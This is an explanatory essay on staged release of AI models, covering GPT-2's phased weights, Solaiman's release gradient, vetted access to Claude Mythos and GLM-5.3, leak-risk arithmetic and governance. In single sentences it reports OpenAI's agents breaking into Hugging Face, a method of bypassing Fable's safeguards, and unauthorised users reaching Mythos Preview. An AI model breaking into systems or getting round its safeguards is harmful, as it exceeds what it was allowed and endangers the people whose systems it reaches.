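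With hosted access, the developer can later tighten the filters, close accounts or switch the model off, whether the users are the general public or a small vetted group. Transferring the weights, even to one approved laboratory, is irreversible because the developer can't be sure of getting every copy back. It therefore makes sense to learn as much as possible from hosted access before anyone receives the weights.

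### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, in four sizes. It worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in e-mails or automate abuse on social media, so it published only the smallest version at first. It released the other three over the next nine months.

| Month in 2019 | Weights published | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
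| February | 124 million | A paper on the model |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's plan to use findings from the smaller models when deciding whether to release the larger ones. Each release was irreversible because it made another set of weights public. Studying the smaller models also could not reveal a danger that appeared only in the largest. OpenAI therefore arranged for four outside research groups to study the model, either through a restricted interface or under a legal agreement. The agreement allowed only approved uses and required an update every four weeks. Partners had to show OpenAI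 any paper 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether people believed news stories that GPT-2 had written. When the researchers picked the most readable stories, people found those from the 355-million-weight version credible about 66 per cent of the time. They found stories from the two larger versions credible around 75 per cent of the time, about the same as real New York Times articles. In a second test, without hand-picking, the step from 774 million to 1.5 billion weights made less difference than the step from 355 million to 774 million. This suggested that publishing the largest version would add relatively little risk of believable fake news.

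The delay also gave OpenAI time to work on detection. Its simple detector correctly classified 88 per cent of texts for the smallest version but only 74 per cent for the largest, where guessing would score 50 per cent. By November it had a detector that was about 95 per cent accurate on the largest version, although its accuracy depended on how the user generated the text.

The evidence on actual misuse was weaker. OpenAI monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but only a few explicit plans and no clear sharing of malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. They acknowledged that this monitoring would miss governments and sophisticated criminals. They also wrote that examples of misuse would affect the timing of later releases, but did not specify how much misuse would have made them keep the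 largest version private.

In August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could. A student at the Technical University of Munich had also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing after talking to other researchers. OpenAI had tried to find out how far these replication efforts had got, mostly without success. Its delay therefore kept a comparable model from the public for about six months, and the last three months of the delay achieved much less.

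### Release as a gradient

Irene Solaiman, the first author of the GPT-2 report, generalised the idea after moving to Hugging Face. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. The last column of the table adds whether the developer can still withdraw access.

| Level | What outsiders receive | Example | Reversible |
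|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | DeepMind's Gopher | Yes |
| Staged | Access in steps | GPT-2 | Depends on the step |
| Hosted | A website or chatbot | Midjourney | Yes |
| Cloud or API | A connection through which their own programs can query the model | GPT-3 | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | The weights, training data and code | BLOOM | No |

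Staged release fits awkwardly on this list because it is a way of moving through the other levels. The scale still shows that as a model becomes more open, outsiders can examine it more thoroughly, but the developer finds it harder to prevent misuse.

Solaiman considered gated downloads unreliable because researchers may share passwords or files with colleagues, but still thought a gate was better than nothing. Restricted access has a mixed record. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion through hosted access in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later. LLaMA's gate lasted about a week, while AlphaFold 3's has held without a known leak since 2024. These famous cases aren't a representative sample, but they show that a stage can end long before the developer has learned anything from it. Solaiman estimated that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks,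 and sometimes years.

### Claude Mythos Preview and vetted access

In 2026 the leading American developers relied mostly on vetting users and kept the weights private. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not offer it to the public, because the model was so good at finding security flaws that software companies needed time to prepare. Willison (2026) agreed with the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

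*Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page for the access programme, describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start". The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to 100 million dollars' worth of free use.

About six weeks later, some 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). The slow part of the work was now verifying the flaws, reporting them to the right people and writing fixes. The head start is useful because it gives the partners time to make those fixes.

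Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. It wanted "highly robust safeguards" against misuse for hacking before allowing general access, and believed no developer yet had them. By June it had released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards and Mythos 5 to vetted partners only. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, follow the same pattern. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. A developer couldn't maintain this distinction with open weights, because users could remove the safeguards.

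Vetting did not keep out all unauthorized users. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location using information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. They reportedly did not use the model for attacks. They still had access two weeks after the announcement, so a reversible stage protects only to the extent that the developer can notice problems. But Anthropic could still shut them out, because they were using its service and had not taken the weights.

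The American government tested reversibility in a different way in June, when its export directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic announced the withdrawal the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic objected that the government was acting on a narrow method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and that this method revealed nothing other public models could not do. The power to withdraw a model is useful in an emergency, but it also lets a government or a company cut off hundreds of millions of users for a poor reason.

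### How a small risk adds up

With hosted access, a developer can recover from one careless partner, but one leaked copy of the weights ends the stage for good. The earlier calculation for research-only releases, in which each of *n* recipients independently leaks the file with probability *p*, gives the chance of containment as

(1 − p)^n.

The table shows this probability for three values of *p*. The first two rows correspond roughly to the number of organisations in Project Glasswing before and after its expansion, although those organisations received hosted access rather than the weights.

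| Recipients | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | 95.1% | 60.5% |
| 200 | 98.0% | 81.9% | 13.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | Below 0.01% |

The value of *p* has to cover the whole time a recipient keeps the file. If the risk is 0.1 per cent per year, the chance of containment with 50 recipients falls to 86 per cent after three years.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. Recipients may use the same cloud company, hire the same contractors or run software with the same flaw. The people who reached Mythos Preview took advantage of a contractor's access and another company's data breach, neither of which was the fault of a partner in the programme. Let *q* be the probability that some shared weakness exposes the file, whatever the individual recipients do. Containment then has probability

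(1 − q)(1 − p)^n.

With *q* at 5 per cent and *p* at 0.1 per cent, this is about 90 per cent for 50 recipients. Choosing fewer recipients cannot raise it above 95 per cent, so the developer would do better to fix the shared weakness.

Dependence can also make the simple formula too pessimistic. If the entire 0.1 per cent risk came from one supplier that all 1,000 recipients used, either every copy would be exposed or none would, so the chance of containment would be 99.9 per cent, not 37 per cent.

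Nobody knows the value of *p* either, because it varies between recipients and models, and a private leak may never be discovered. A small first stage without a known leak is weak evidence that *p* is low. Even if *p* were 5 per cent, a group of 50 would have about an 8 per cent chance of not leaking the weights. If a developer took that as reassurance and admitted 1,000 more recipients, the weights would almost certainly leak. Solaiman and colleagues recognised in 2019 that every additional partner increased the risk of hacks and leaks, but did not try to estimate the increase.

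### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

The Chinese developer Z.ai briefly used vetted access before publishing the weights. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would delay the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai had trained the model to find and exploit flaws, but the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, states that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

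Z.ai published the weights after the two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It had acknowledged beforehand that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. In October, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before the fixed browser reaches users. An attack of this kind needs only one click from the victim.

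Two weeks may be enough to find an obvious fault in a model's safeguards, but it gives the rest of the world very little time to prepare. Anthropic's partners were still working through their list of flaws after six weeks. Users could also remove, in September, any safeguards that Z.ai had strengthened in August.

Publishing the weights also had benefits. Z.ai's models had found more than 2,400 security flaws by then, and Z.ai offered free scans to the maintainers of open-source software. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated with the earlier GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests. A vetting programme can also mistakenly exclude defenders who turn out to need the model.

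### Whether rivals make a delay worthless

Holding back a model's weights for a year achieves little if a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model after three months. Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by looking for the earlier closed model that a new open-weight model matches.

| Source and date | Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
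|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured in 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short exercises, but nearly seven months behind on a simulated company-network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's later figure is for GLM-5.3 and comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

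The measured lag also depends on whether the benchmark is public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may be preparing their models for the public tests, deliberately or not. If so, the usual figures make open models look closer to closed ones than they are.

A six-month lag still has some value. AISI calls it preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have something similar without safeguards. This works well for software flaws because a repair can remove a flaw permanently. It doesn't work well for other harms, such as deepfakes. Nobody can alter a woman's photographs to stop a future image model from making deepfakes of her, so a six-month delay would mostly just postpone them.

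The lag therefore sets a rough limit on how long it is useful for a developer to wait. If a stage lasts longer than the lag, outsiders can get a comparable model elsewhere, as they could with GPT-2 from August 2019 onward. A developer can try to extend the useful period by agreeing on release timing with its rivals, and Solaiman and colleagues urged laboratories to communicate more about planned releases. Such agreements are harder to reach when the rivals are in different countries and each gains customers by publishing first.

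### Research and the concentration of power

Staged release limits independent researchers in many of the same ways as locked weights would, because hosted access usually lets them only send questions and read answers. AISI supports some restrictions on dangerous models, but some of its safety research requires access to weights. It also points out that an open-weight model gives users a stable basis for their work, since the developer cannot change or retire it. A published experiment on a hosted model may be impossible to repeat a year later.

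Researchers may also become cautious if the developer can revoke their access. OpenAI's agreement for GPT-2 let the company block papers only for safety reasons, but the company would have decided what counted as a safety reason. Each partnership also took long negotiations, which favours institutions with lawyers. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once for several models, as some genetics databases do. More capable interfaces can also help, for example by letting researchers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers. These measures would make much outside testing possible, but not work that requires examining a model's internals.

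One objection to staged release is that it lets a few companies decide who may use the most capable systems. Solaiman observed that large companies already have the computing power, data and customers, and that gated access leaves the critical decisions with them. Most of the named launch partners in Project Glasswing were large American technology companies, which gained early use of a model their smaller competitors could not get. Anthropic can reasonably answer that these companies run software that billions of people use, and it later broadened the programme. Still, a hospital in a country outside the programme had to wait for others to repair its software.

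Advocates of open weights also argue that attackers are few and defenders are many. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). A critic in the same article called this overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Each claim may be true of different defenders. Hugging Face had engineers who could use an open-weight model during a break-in, but most hospitals don't have such engineers.

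### Who decides on the next step

One way to reduce a developer's power is to let someone else choose the early users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to do this. The board would admit a wider range of testers, who might find uses that the developer's chosen partners would miss. Testers would also have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering report. The paper also recommended independent audits during a staged release, while the developer can still act on the results.

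In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) discussed two possible rules, in a passage that Henderson and Lemley quote. The government could require staged release, with developers widening access as they evaluated the effects, or it could require an agency to review and approve a model's licence before the weights were released. Staged release would apply while the developer still had control. Licence review would be worth much less on its own, because an agency cannot make an anonymous user obey a licence, however well it is worded.

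American policy since then has dealt mainly with closed models, which their developers can still withdraw. In 2026 the White House set up a voluntary review of certain closed models for cybersecurity risks. The Next Web reported in August that the review did not cover open-weight models. Sobhan reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A ban on open weights is under discussion, and Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could implement one.

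Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent and based on technical facts. Such a process would need a standard for deciding whether a model is ready for its next stage.

### Four tests for a stage

The record suggests four questions for a developer to answer in writing before each stage begins.

1. Can we reverse it? A developer that is unsure of a model's risks should choose a stage it can end, and should know how it would discover unauthorised users.
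2. What will we measure? Hosted access produces records of what people ask for, while a download leaves the developer watching public forums. Records from vetted defenders have a weakness of their own, because they don't show what a criminal would try.
3. What result would stop the next step? Without an answer, a developer can interpret almost any finding as a reason to continue, especially when a competitor is about to publish.
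4. Would it remain safe if every copy leaked today? This includes the developer's own copy, which hackers or employees could steal even if nobody else has the weights.

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | No, once each size was public | Yes | For two weeks |
| Measured | Credibility, detection, bias, public talk of misuse | Flaws that partners found | Safety and security controls |
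| Would stop the next step | Signs of misuse, at no stated level | Lack of robust safeguards | Unclear |
| Safe if leaked | Probably | No, by Anthropic's account | Z.ai published it anyway |

The fourth test is the hardest for gated downloads to pass. If a model would be safe in everyone's hands, the gate mainly protects the developer's business or helps it keep track of users. When a leak would be dangerous, the developer should keep the weights on its own servers, because the security of a gated release depends on the least careful recipient. AlphaFold 3 is a reasonable candidate for a gate because its terms mainly protect Google DeepMind's commercial interests, so a leak would probably harm the company more than the public. A developer can also try to make a leak less dangerous, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, but it has to do so before releasing the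 first copy.
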